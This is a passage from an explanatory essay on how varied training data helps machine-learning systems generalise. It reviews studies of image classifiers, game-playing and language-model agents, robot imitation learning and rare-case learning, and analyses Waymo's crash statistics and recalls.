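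In the last row, the network represents a red square with a list of numbers close to the sum of a list for "red" and a list for "square". If the match were exact, the difference between a red square and a red circle would be the same as the difference between a blue square and a blue circle, so the fourth could be calculated from the other three. Uselis and colleagues proved that if the match is exact and the lists are sufficiently independent, two combinations per value are enough to train a classifier that gets all the others right. With ten colours and ten shapes, 20 combinations would be enough instead of 100.

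The proof is encouraging, but the networks acquired this structure only after training on three-quarters of the combinations in the grid. That is feasible for two features but not for the 20 features of a driving scene. The accuracies are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the test pictures to choose the best point in each network's training.

Networks pretrained on large image collections already had part of the structure. Uselis and colleagues, using only two combinations per value, could read some features from CLIP or DINOv2, another large vision network, with over 90 per cent accuracy on new combinations. CLIP did best with colour and DINOv2 with shape, but neither was reliable on every feature. They also counted adjective-noun pairs in a LAION collection of 400 million pictures and found that most possible pairs never occurred, with "melted apple" among the rare or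 missing ones.

### How different the new cases were

The networks these researchers trained from scratch were all tiny by current standards, and the test cases had much in common with the training cases. A regression task on the far side of the sphere is still a weighted sum of the same kind of random numbers. The moved coin looked exactly like the coin in training, and every combination left out of training had a familiar colour and shape. These experiments do not show what varied training examples do for a case with a wholly new feature or a different kind of rule.

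Even in regression, a transformer that succeeds on new weights may not have learned a general method. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) describes a 12-layer transformer trained on problems with five unknown weights. The transformer became much less accurate when the researchers changed the distribution of the targets, although gradient descent can solve the same problems easily. A network with a different design, applied repeatedly, had 10,000 times less error on the unfamiliar targets.

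The thresholds are also hard to apply to language models. Raventós and colleagues could count their tasks because each was a list of eight numbers. They note that it is unclear how to divide a large body of text into tasks or measure how varied those tasks are. A developer therefore cannot use the thresholds to tell whether a dataset is varied enough for more of the same data to help with new tasks.

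## Does adding training environments make agents and robots more general?

Researchers have measured how many training environments an agent needs, because nobody can calculate it in advance. They began with video games, where a program can generate as many levels as they want. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels of CoinRun, the game in which Langosco and colleagues' agents later ran past the coin. Every agent got the same amount of practice and was then tested on new levels. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did much worse on new levels than on the ones they had trained on, and the gap was still noticeable at 16,000. The best agents trained on a new level every time they played, about two million in all.

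In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment with 16 games. Agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels before they played new levels as well as old ones. In many of the games, once the training set was large enough, adding levels raised scores even on the training levels, perhaps because the easier levels prepared agents for the harder ones. The researchers also trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, sending them back to the start whenever they failed. These agents got through the first several levels but did very badly when the order was random.

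All the new levels came from the same generator as the training levels, and no agent had to play a game it hadn't trained on. Cobbe and colleagues cite experiments by Justesen and others in which agents' success on human-designed levels depended strongly on which generators had made their training levels. The counts therefore measure how many training levels an agent needs to do well on new levels from the same generator.

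### Language-model agents

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train small Qwen2.5 language models as agents in one environment at a time, then tested them in five. WebShop is an online shop, SearchQA consists of questions that require a search engine, TextCraft involves making items from the game Minecraft, AlfWorld consists of household chores described in text, and BabyAI is a world of grid squares. The environments differ in their commands, what the agent observes and the background knowledge they require.

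Training carried over well to new tasks in the same environment. Training the 7-billion-weight model only on the easier shopping tasks raised its score on the harder ones from 17.4 to 77.5. The table gives the same model's scores after it trained on all the tasks in one environment.

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | AlfWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of them | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
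| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| AlfWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

On average, training in one environment raised the score there by 41 points and in the others by 3.4 points. The largest gain in another environment was in the shop, after training on search questions. The untrained model tended to paste the whole request into the shop's search bar, while the trained one picked out the key details. Training in other environments rarely improved scores much in AlfWorld and SearchQA, which reject any command that isn't exactly right and give little feedback. For example, AlfWorld returns "Nothing happens." for every invalid command.

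Training in BabyAI cut the shopping score by almost two-thirds. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the agent came to depend on the list. That cannot fully explain the drop, because the same training nearly doubled the shopping score of their 3-billion-weight model, from 15.3 to 28.4.

Training in a second environment did not reliably improve agents' scores in the remaining three. An agent trained in TextCraft and then BabyAI scored 23.0 in the shopping environment, down from 38.3 after TextCraft alone. But agents trained in all five environments, one after another, kept most of what they had learned and did about as well as an agent trained on a mixture of them. A developer who can list the environments where an agent will work can therefore train it in each one in turn.

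Five environments may be too few. In *EnvScaler*, Song, Chang and colleagues (2026) had language models write 191 simulated services, each with its own database, rules and tools, much as Zhang and colleagues recommend in their position paper. They trained Qwen3 models to imitate a stronger model's work in 140 of the services, then trained them with reinforcement learning in the other 51. The 8-billion-parameter model's scores rose on three public tests of tool use, from 28.9 to 41.9, from 38.2 to 44.8 and from 60.0 to 72.5.

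The test services were new but mostly similar to the training ones. In both, the agent reads a request, calls tools and changes records. The themes of the 191 services also came from existing collections of tool-use tasks, so some of the gain may come from the kind of test-inspired environments Sutskever complained about. Scores rose fastest between 0 and 20 services and more slowly after that. Each added service also brought more training examples, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

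One part of the first test comes close to measuring a kind of failure held out of training. The agent lacks a tool it needs and has to get it from the user, a situation that Song and colleagues say was missing from the training data. Imitation training raised the 8-billion-weight model's score on ordinary cases from 32 to 47 per cent, but its score on the missing-tool cases went from 33.5 to 33.0. The 4-billion-weight model rose from 20 to 24 per cent on the missing-tool cases, and reinforcement learning raised it to 34, only about where the larger model had started.

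In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the number of training problems fixed at 20,000. They trained one copy of an 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model on a single type of problem, in which the model writes a program that turns given inputs into given outputs. They trained another copy on 5,000 of these problems and 5,000 each of three other types: working out which input produced an output, predicting a program's output, and finding an input that makes a program fail a test.

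The copy of Qwen3 trained on four types of task did better on mathematics, which this training did not include. On programming problems, it did slightly worse with one attempt but better when it had ten attempts and only one had to succeed. Mathematics differs from all four types, so the gain there is better evidence of broad transfer than the tests of new services. But Qwen3 had already been trained on plenty of mathematics, and the varied training may have helped it use existing knowledge. Adding more problems of a familiar type helped less. Gains levelled off early whether the model trained on 25,000 real programming problems or 81,000.

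### Changing the software around the agent

An agent also depends on its harness, the software that gives it instructions, offers it tools, returns their results, trims its history and sets the order of work. In *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Song and colleagues (2026) made three versions of each of these five components, which gives 3^5 = 243 possible harnesses. They kept the tasks the same and chose 18 harnesses for training, so that each version of a component appeared with each version of every other component in exactly two harnesses.

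They tested the agents on new tasks, using 18 harnesses left out of training and also Claude Code, Anthropic's coding software. The table shows the percentage of tasks in one of their three test sets that a 4-billion-weight model completed.

| Harnesses in training | New combinations | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 18.1 | 33.9 |
| 1 | 37.3 | 39.0 |
| 3, covering every version once | 48.8 | 43.8 |
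| 18 at random | 47.9 | 42.8 |
| 18 chosen for balance | 52.8 | 45.4 |

The new combinations contain only familiar parts, like Uselis and colleagues' new pairings of colour and shape. Claude Code is different software that was not in the training set, and there the advantage of training on 18 balanced harnesses over a single one shrinks from 15 points to 6. On a harder test set of professional work, training on one harness lowered the model's score in Claude Code from 6.8 to 5.8 per cent, while training on 18 raised it to 14.8 per cent. For a larger model, varied training barely changed the score on the original harness, where it fell from 59.8 to 59.6.

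### Robots in new places

Robots usually learn by imitating demonstrations, and each demonstration takes a person's time. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin and colleagues (2024) asked whether that time is better spent on more demonstrations or on more places and objects. They used a hand-held gripper to record people pouring water and positioning a computer mouse. In one experiment, they recorded 120 demonstrations with each of 32 objects in one place. In another, they used one object in 32 places. They then trained robots on different numbers of objects, places and demonstrations, and tested them on eight objects or places left out of training.

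Scores rose steadily with the number of training objects or places. With eight training objects, robots scored above 0.8 out of 1 on new ones, and with 32 they scored above 0.9. New places were harder than new objects. Additional demonstrations in the same place soon stopped helping, and using all of them was hardly better than using half. Lin and colleagues then trained robots on two other tasks, folding towels and unplugging chargers, using demonstrations that four people recorded in one afternoon. These robots succeeded about 90 per cent of the time with new objects in new places.

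They describe the improvement as a power law. *Choose What to Manipulate* (2026) fits one to two other tasks, in which the robot also gets a box marking the target object:

shortfall from a perfect score = β × (number of training objects)^α

The exponent α was −0.76 for one task and −0.72 for the other. With an exponent of −0.75, doubling the number of objects removes about 40 per cent of the shortfall, and removing 90 per cent takes about 22 times as many objects. The actual gains may be smaller, since the same study found that they level off sooner than a power law implies.

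Lin and colleagues trained each robot on one task and tested it on new objects from the same category, so a robot trained on 32 bottles was tested on another bottle. *Robot Utility Models* (2024) likewise reports 90 per cent success with new objects in new places, and one of its main lessons is that data matters more than the training algorithm. Its robots could also check their work and try again, so the figure does not measure the effect of training data alone. Variety does not improve every ability. According to *The Curse of Precision* (2026), a robot can cope well with new surroundings and still lack the accuracy for delicate work, which depends on other data.

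In *π0.5* (2025), the robotics company Physical Intelligence tested a larger system of the same name on several household tasks. Its researchers trained versions of the model on data from between 3 and 104 places, keeping the number of distinct training samples equal, and tested them in mock kitchens and bedrooms. Performance generally improved with the number of places. The version trained on 104 places did about as well in the test rooms as one trained on data from those rooms.

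That result is the strongest support the absorption claim could get, because collecting data from the test rooms themselves would have added little. But it depended on a much wider mixture of data from other robots, laboratory tasks and the web. Without that mixture, the robot did much worse, whether or not it had trained in the test rooms.

The robot's performance improved more slowly on objects from unfamiliar categories than on new examples of familiar ones. Removing web pictures and captions from the training data made little difference to chores with familiar kinds of object, but it significantly reduced performance on the unfamiliar categories. A robot can learn what a word in an instruction refers to from pictures of the object, even if no robot has ever handled one. The robot still had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles and with spills hidden behind its own arm, and it sometimes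 opened and closed the same drawer several times.

### Training on corrected failures

Demonstrations usually show a person succeeding, so a robot that drops something may be in a situation its training data never included. In *Failing Forward*, Zheng, Marri and colleagues (2026) let a simulated robot running π0.5 fail, used a planning program to work out how to recover, and added the recoveries to the training data. They then tested the robot on the training tasks and on three altered tasks: lifting a cylinder of unfamiliar shape and colour, stacking cubes on a cluttered table, and sorting unfamiliar fruit.

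| Training | Five familiar tasks, average | Cylinder | Cluttered cubes | Fruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes only | 56.0% | 14.7% | 16.0% | 10.7% |
| Corrected failures added | 70.0% | 53.3% | 41.3% | 54.7% |
| Full method | 80.3% | 62.7% | 48.0% | 64.0% |

The corrections produced an average gain of 14 points on the familiar tasks and 36 on the changed ones. This suggests that they did more than fix the failures they contained, which would have helped most on the familiar tasks. The changed tasks probably gained more because regaining a lost grip takes similar movements whatever the object, and the robot loses its grip more often on unfamiliar objects. They also left more room for improvement, since the original robot nearly always failed at them.

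A weakness of the comparison is that the corrections were additional data, and Zheng and colleagues do not report the effect of adding the same number of ordinary successes instead. The changed tasks, such as lifting a cylinder upright instead of a peg, also closely resembled the training tasks.

The full method uses the failures themselves as well as the corrections. The robot model builds each movement by starting from random numbers and adjusting them in steps. One part of the model, trained on successes, proposes each adjustment, and a second part, trained on failures, predicts the adjustment that would lead to a failed movement. The method pushes the robot away from the second prediction with a strength of

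α × (1 − cosine of the angle between the two adjustments)

where α is a constant. If the two parts agree, as they often do while the arm is still reaching for the object, the cosine is 1 and there is no push. If they point in opposite directions, the push is 2α. A real robot arm picked up a cube in 92 per cent of 50 trials with this push and in 50 per cent without it, though the cube was not a new object.

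### Moved cameras and blocked paths

Robots that nearly always succeed on a standard test can depend heavily on its details. LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) describes robots that reach for an object after someone has removed it, or make almost the same movements when the instruction is replaced with nonsense. It adds 42 kinds of change to the LIBERO tasks, of which 22 are in place from the start, such as a moved camera, and 20 happen while the robot is working, such as an obstacle appearing in its path.

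All 17 robot models in the comparison did worse when the tasks were altered. Their success rates ranged from 64 to 98 per cent on the unaltered tasks, and fell by 25 to 42 percentage points with the changes made in advance and by 17 to 33 with those made during the task. Rewording the instruction did little harm. It may be possible to repair some of the loss without new training data, because pausing the robot after a disturbance raised success by 19 to 28 points for four of the five models tested this way, although it lowered the fifth model's success by 16.

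Pairs of changes were much worse than single ones. π0.5 succeeded 70 per cent of the time under one change and 92.5 per cent under another. If the two changes caused failures independently, it would succeed about 65 per cent of the time under both, but the actual rate was only 12.5 per cent. I would be careful with this result because all five models fell to between 9 and 13 per cent under that pair, close to one in eight, and there were eight test tasks. The two changes together may have made seven of the tasks almost impossible for any of these models.

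The benchmark's designers also trained π0.5 on five kinds of change, using eight tasks with ten demonstrations each, and tested it on other tasks with the same kinds of change. Average success rose from 48 to 70 per cent, and more than two-thirds of that gain came from obstacles.

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle in the path | 19.8% | 96.3% |
| Robot's own position altered | 78.7% | 91.7% |
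| Camera moved | 8.1% | 20.8% |
| Object moved | 61.9% | 68.8% |
| Destination moved | 71.0% | 73.2% |

A robot that has learned to go round an obstacle can do so in many tasks. But when the camera moves, each position in the picture matches a different position on the table, and a few dozen demonstrations were not enough for the robot to learn to work out the new positions.

These tests used the same kinds of change as the training, so they do not show whether the repair carries over to other kinds. In one comparison from the same study, training on one benchmark's changes gave no measurable protection against another's. The model OpenVLA-OFT+ had trained on altered tasks from an earlier benchmark, LIBERO-Plus. Under the 22 changes made in advance, it succeeded 59.2 per cent of the time, while a similar model without that training succeeded 59.3 per cent of the time. Under the changes made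 during the task, the figures were 63.8 and 64.3 per cent.

### Spending a fixed budget

For the same amount of training data, variety has usually helped more than repetition. Lin and colleagues' robots gained more from demonstrations in new places than from extra demonstrations in old ones, and the Qwen3 model improved more in mathematics when trained on four types of programming problem than on four times as many problems of one type. But variety mostly helps with whatever was varied, such as the rooms a robot works in or the harness an agent uses. When the gains extended further, the added data seem to have included something the new cases also required, such as the names of objects or a way to recover a dropped one. Agents and robots have had more trouble with changes in how they perceive or act on their surroundings, such as a moved camera or a program with strict commands.

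Maximum variety is not always best. In the harness experiment, Bai and colleagues also trained an agent on all 243 harnesses with the same budget. It did worse than the agent trained on 18, even though it had practised with the harnesses used in the test. Each training run contained about 4,800 pairings of a task with a harness, which comes to about 270 per harness with 18 harnesses and about 20 with 243. The set of 18 still contained every pair of component versions, so the agent trained on it got more practice with each harness without missing any of those pairs.

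Choosing examples for their similarity to the test did not help in the one study that tried it. Song and colleagues split their simulated services into the half most like a public test and the half least like it. Models trained on either half scored about the same, and both clearly beat the untrained model. Similarity may still matter in other cases, because even the least similar services involved calling tools and updating records.

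Targeted data can help far more than broader data when developers know what will go wrong. Ten demonstrations in each of eight tasks nearly eliminated failures caused by obstacles, while broader practice with LIBERO-Plus did not improve average success on the new benchmark. Developers can also use "factored scaling curves", mentioned in *Teach and Grow* (2026), to estimate whether a robot would gain most from more data on, say, lighting or camera position. None of these studies compared data from corrected failures with data from new places on the same budget, so it is unclear which would help a robot more in an unfamiliar home.

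The answer will also depend on how much it costs to add new environments. Song and colleagues paid about $1 to generate a simulated service and 6 cents for each scenario within it, so a new service cost as much as 16 more scenarios in an old one. To add another kitchen to its training data, a robot company has to find one and send people to record in it.

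## How much data rare situations require, and what driving shows

A robot company has to go looking for another kitchen, but a company with cars on the road collects new situations just by driving. It still doesn't know how many kinds it has yet to meet. The statistician I. J. Good published a simple way to estimate this in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. The Good–Turing estimate is

chance that the next observation is of an unseen kind ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of observations)

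If engineers log 10,000 unusual events and find 400 kinds that occurred only once, about 4 per cent of future events will be of a kind missing from the log. This is because an event picked at random from the log can stand in for the next one. No other event in the log is of the same kind only if that kind occurred once, which is true of 400 of the 10,000 events.

The estimate doesn't require a list of the missing kinds, but it assumes that future events come from the same mix as past ones, so engineers can't use a log from Phoenix to make an estimate for Atlanta. It also depends on how finely they sort events. If "stopped fire engine" and "stopped fire engine at night" count as two kinds, more kinds will have occurred only once. The 4 per cent is how often a car will meet something new, not how often it will fail, since a car that brakes for any large object in its lane may respond correctly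 the first time it meets a sofa.

### Why one encounter may not be enough

Even when a rare case is in the data, a network may need to see it many times to learn it. *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) argues that common cases keep disturbing the weights that a rare case depends on. Both researchers work at Mobileye, which sells driver-assistance and self-driving systems.

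In their model, 90% of training examples are of one common type with two equally good answers, as when a driver could pass an obstacle on either side. The data records only one of the two, chosen at random. Many rare cases make up the other 10%, and each has a single right answer. The network trains on one example at a time for T steps.

A rare case with probability p appears about pT times in T training examples. Each time, gradient descent pushes the relevant weights in the same direction, so the signal adds up to about pT.

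The common examples push the weights too. Their answers are random, so the pushes cancel on average but not exactly, just as someone who bets a pound on each of T coin flips typically ends up about √T pounds ahead or behind. Only part of each push affects the rare case, because the inputs have d dimensions and a push in a random direction has a component of about 1/√d along any one of them. The accumulated noise in the rare case is therefore about √(T/d).

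Dividing signal by noise gives

pT / √(T/d) = p√(Td)

The network can learn the case reliably only when this ratio is at least about 1. Squaring both sides and rearranging gives

T ≥ 1 / (d p²), roughly

With d = 1,000 and p = 10⁻⁶, that is 10⁹ steps. The case would first appear after about a million steps, but it would have to appear about a thousand times for the signal to stand out from the noise.

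This explains why it can help to show rare cases more often than they occur. Raising p a thousandfold, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³, cuts the training required, T, a millionfold, from about 10⁹ to about 10³, ignoring constants. The saving is this large only while p is below 1/d. At p = 10⁻³, a single encounter is enough, and raising p further only makes that encounter come sooner. Engineers also can't do this for every case at once, because a thousand cases that each made up a thousandth of the training data would take up all of it.

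### The cost of a long tail

The total amount of data needed depends on how many rare cases there are and how quickly they become rarer. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume a Zipf distribution, in which the case ranked i by frequency has probability proportional to i^(−β). A smaller β puts more of the total probability in rare cases.

Suppose the network has learned every case more common than rank i and fails on the rest. Its error ε is the total probability of the cases from rank i onwards, which is proportional to i^(1−β). So i is proportional to ε^(−1/(β−1)), and the next case to learn has a probability p proportional to ε^(β/(β−1)). Substituting this into the formula for T gives

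T ∝ 1 / (d ε^(2β/(β−1)))

With β = 1.25, the exponent is 10, so halving the error takes 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as many steps. If one encounter with each case were enough, T would be about 1/p, the exponent would be 5, and halving the error would take 32 times as many steps. The table compares these two multiples for other values of β.

| β | Increase in T to halve the error, if one encounter is enough | Increase with noise |
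|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times | 16 times |
| 1.5 | 8 times | 64 times |
| 1.25 | 32 times | 1,024 times |

The middle column also gives roughly the factor by which a log must grow to halve the Good–Turing estimate. When the tail is heavy, it takes much more data just to encounter the rare cases, and in this model noise squares the factor by which the data must grow.

### How far to trust the derivation

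In Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's model, each rare case can have an arbitrary answer, and they suggest choosing the answers at random, so learning one case gives no information about the next. The formula therefore gives what learning the tail requires when each repair fixes only one case. Because the model assumes this, the formula can't be evidence that real repairs are that narrow. If 100 equally rare cases depended on the same weights and had the same answer, their signals would add up. In effect, p would be 100 times larger and T would be 10,000 times smaller.

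The noise may also fade as the network learns. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give a set of weights that solves their task, in which every unit that serves the rare cases outputs zero on the common examples. A ReLU unit that outputs zero passes no gradient back to its incoming weights, so the common examples would stop disturbing those weights once a network came close to this solution. The noise estimate is therefore probably more accurate for early training than for late training.

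Their evidence that real networks learn this slowly is also weaker than they suggest. They cite the "Chinchilla law" for language models as showing that error falls as T^(−α) with α below 0.1. At α = 0.1, cutting the error a hundredfold takes 10²⁰ times as much data. But in the Chinchilla paper itself, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues fitted

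loss = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens of training text. Exponents below 0.1 match an earlier paper, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which found 0.076 for weights and 0.095 for data. Its formulas had no constant term like the 1.69, which stands for the unpredictability of text that no model can remove.

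With an exponent of 0.28, cutting the part of the loss due to limited data a hundredfold takes about 14 million times as much data. That is far less than the 10²⁰ times required with an exponent of 0.1, but still out of reach for most purposes. In the Zipf model, an exponent of 0.28 corresponds to a β of about 2.3, which gives a much lighter tail than 1.25. Neither exponent comes from driving, and a language model's loss is not a failure rate. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua don't report a measured β for driving scenes either. They use 1.25 as an example because it reproduces an exponent of 0.1.

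The argument still gives a good reason to concentrate training on rare cases, because the benefit of raising p doesn't depend on the exact shape of the tail. It is less useful for predicting how many miles a self-driving company needs.

### Training on the worst named scenario

In *Driving The Long Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose a different training goal, which they call scenario boosting. Ordinary training lowers the average loss. If a fallen motorcyclist appears in one scene in ten million, a network can fail on every such scene and barely raise that average.

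An older method, boosting, repeatedly gives more weight to the examples that the current model gets wrong. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe its goal as lowering the loss on the single worst example. The worst example may simply have the wrong label, and training would then concentrate on a mistake in the data. Boosting also can't supply variations of a rare case that the training set lacks. Scenario boosting instead adjusts the weights to reduce

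the largest, over named scenarios s, of [the average loss over many variations of s]

Suppose a mislabelled picture has a loss of 10, while 499 similar pictures of pedestrians with hidden legs have a loss of 2 each. Boosting on single examples would focus training on the mislabelled picture. Scenario boosting uses the average loss of all 500 pictures, which the mislabelled one raises only from 2 to 2.016. Training then focuses on the whole hidden-legs group, provided no other scenario has a higher average.

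Mobileye uses an AI agent called Meteor to find scenarios that its driving network handles badly. A vision-language model, which processes pictures and text together, has already described each clip in Mobileye's library in about 120 words and scored it for rarity and other properties. Meteor examines the driving network's failures and proposes a cause, for example that the network overlooks pedestrians unless their head, torso and legs are all visible. It then searches the library for phrases like "feet hidden by car hood" and runs the network on the clips it finds. If the loss on those clips is much higher than average, Meteor accepts the explanation and adds them to the training data. Where the library has too few examples, a generative model makes more.

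Checking an explanation on new clips improves on collecting whatever resembles the last accident, because it can rule out a wrong explanation before anyone trains on it. But the maximum covers only scenarios that Meteor can name. If the network fails on a combination of glare and road texture that is hard to describe, it may still do well on the worst named scenario. Training also can't fix some scenarios, such as fog that hides the road completely, and one of these could stay at the top of the list and take up effort that would reduce other failures.

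Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua don't report failure rates from before and after using Meteor, or results on scenarios kept out of training. Their account therefore supports the reasoning behind scenario boosting but doesn't show that it works.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has a much longer public record. By August 2026 its cars had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Waymo collects rare cases from millions of miles of driving each week and also creates them in simulation. The simulated traffic reacts to the car, so if the car brakes for a driver who cuts across three lanes, the vehicles behind it brake too. A separate AI system, the Critic, looks for bad driving on the road and in simulation.

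Other parts of Waymo's system reduce its dependence on training examples. The cars carry radar and lidar as well as cameras. Lidar measures distances with laser light, so it can detect a solid object in the lane even if the network has never trained on anything like it. Detailed maps let the onboard computer concentrate on what has changed. A separate safety layer checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic laws.

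The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, compared Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers in the same four cities from 2021 to 2024. Waymo had to report even trivial scrapes, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read the crash reports and counted only crashes that a person would normally have reported to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

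The rate was therefore 68 per cent lower. That difference is far too large to be chance, since a count of 64 would typically vary by only about eight. The rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 per cent higher, but Waymo had driven relatively little there. Across all four cities, the rate of crashes with injuries was 81 per cent lower.

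The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes two limits of the comparison. Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the study period, which account for 22 per cent of the crashes that human drivers report to the police. The cars also often drive empty, so there are fewer people to injure. Fifty million miles is also too few to show much about a kind of accident that happens once in a hundred million miles.

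### Floods, school buses and closed lanes

Waymo's recalls show how its robotaxis failed in some less common situations. A robotaxi recall usually means a software update or a restriction on where the car drives, and the company has to explain the defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator.

Waymo's account of the flood recall in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty car that detected possibly impassable water on a 40-mile-an-hour road in April 2026, slowed down and drove on. As a temporary repair, Waymo began that day to keep its cars away from places and weather with a higher risk of flooded, faster roads. This did not keep the cars out of every flood. A month later, Waymo suspended service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas, as SFist (2026)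 reports.

The school-bus failures began with software that Waymo released in August 2025, which changed how its cars predict what other road users will do. The cars had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some cars with the new software stopped for a school bus, calculated that they were in the way and drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. Earlier software had the same feature without this fault, so a shortage of school-bus pictures is unlikely to be the main cause.

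Waymo finished updating the cars in November 2025, but the violations continued. At least one had a different cause. In January 2026, a car in Austin stopped for a bus and sent a remote worker a question about whether the bus's signals were active. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past, according to preliminary findings from the US accident investigator (NTSB, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, 2026). Robotaxi companies rely on such workers in difficult situations, according to a letter to the regulator from Senator Edward Markey, who wants the practice investigated (Markey, 2026). A remote worker's help can therefore be the reason a car handles an unfamiliar scene well or badly.

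Waymo also collected new examples. The Austin school district supplied seven buses for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars, and Waymo told The Independent about a joint effort to collect data on different light patterns and conditions. An official told School Transportation News that two or three more violations happened after the test. These are weak evidence against collecting more examples, because Waymo may not yet have trained on the new data when they happened.

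In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the 2025 repair had worked, because most of the known incidents came after it. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Later improvements may have succeeded, although schools were closed for part of that period.

The construction-zone recall is the clearest case of a repair followed by similar failures. In April 2026, Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix six times. In May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the cars had failed to recognise the zones, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. By the end of June, Waymo had installed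 software that recognised the zones better, ranked them above other hazards and slowed the car when it might be in one. It also improved its information about planned closures and made more use of remote workers.

Freeway service resumed on 25 June. In November, California banned Waymo from its freeways after a series of incidents in construction zones, and Waymo stopped using freeways throughout the US, according to *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (The Straits Times). Waymo then issued a new recall because its cars could enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving. It had not finished a remedy at the time. A second recall concerned officers directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision involving a car that had obeyed an officer before something briefly blocked its view of the officer. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On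 The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recalls covered all 4,488 driverless vehicles.

The June repair may have helped with only some kinds of closed lane, just as KataGo's training on some rings left it vulnerable to others. Or it may have reduced the failure rate without making failures rare enough. Waymo's fleet has grown fivefold to nearly 4,000 cars, according to Entrepreneur's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road*. If a fleet drives five times as far and a repair halves the failures per mile, there are still two and a half times as many incidents. The recall reports count incidents but not the closed lanes that cars handled correctly, so outsiders can't calculate the failure rate.

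As a fleet grows, fewer situations can reasonably be called edge cases. A person who drives 10,000 miles a year would meet a once-in-a-million-miles event about once in a century, but a fleet that drives millions of miles a week meets one every week. In a letter to developers in July 2026, NHTSA (2026) listed driverless cars that had entered active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. The agency added, "Emergency scenes are not rare or extreme 'edge cases.'" That is true for fleets of this size. Waymo's cars have probably met many cones and flashing lights, so a lack of examples can't explain all their failures there. "Edge case" better describes the exploding fireworks that at least two Waymo cars drove over on 4 July, which Entrepreneur also describes.

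### Which gains came from data

The crash statistics describe Waymo's whole system, so we can't tell from them how much each part contributed. Much of the improvement over human drivers probably has little to do with edge cases. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, noted that people drive drunk, drowsy or distracted. Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, according to Smart Cities Dive, and avoiding such crashes mostly requires steady attention and a safe distance in ordinary traffic.

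A robotaxi can therefore have a low crash rate and still handle unfamiliar situations poorly. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that for every million miles driven, people have 3.9 crashes in ordinary situations and 0.1 in unfamiliar ones, while a robotaxi has 1.0 and 0.3. The robotaxi has three times as many crashes in unfamiliar situations but about two-thirds fewer overall.

Judging by the recalls, training data was at most part of what repaired the stranger failures. Better recognition of construction zones probably came from training on more of them, though Waymo's filing doesn't give the method. The first flood repair used weather limits and maps. The school-bus repair stopped the car from prioritising traffic flow over waiting for the bus. Restrictions like these work immediately and don't depend on how a network generalises, but they reduce service, and in November 2026 they took Waymo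 off every freeway in the country.

Rules also have gaps. The feature that kept cars from blocking buses was sensible by itself and became dangerous only when another part of the software changed. A safety layer that checks plans against traffic law needs information about the road, such as whether a lane is closed or a bus has its lights on. If that information comes from the same faulty recognition system, the layer will approve plans based on the same mistake.

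Waymo could isolate the effect of the added training in simulation by running the old and new networks through the same construction zones with the same maps, rules and sensors. If the new data contained no floods, running both networks through floods would then test whether the training also helped with a hazard it hadn't covered.

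## Whether alignment training carries over to new situations

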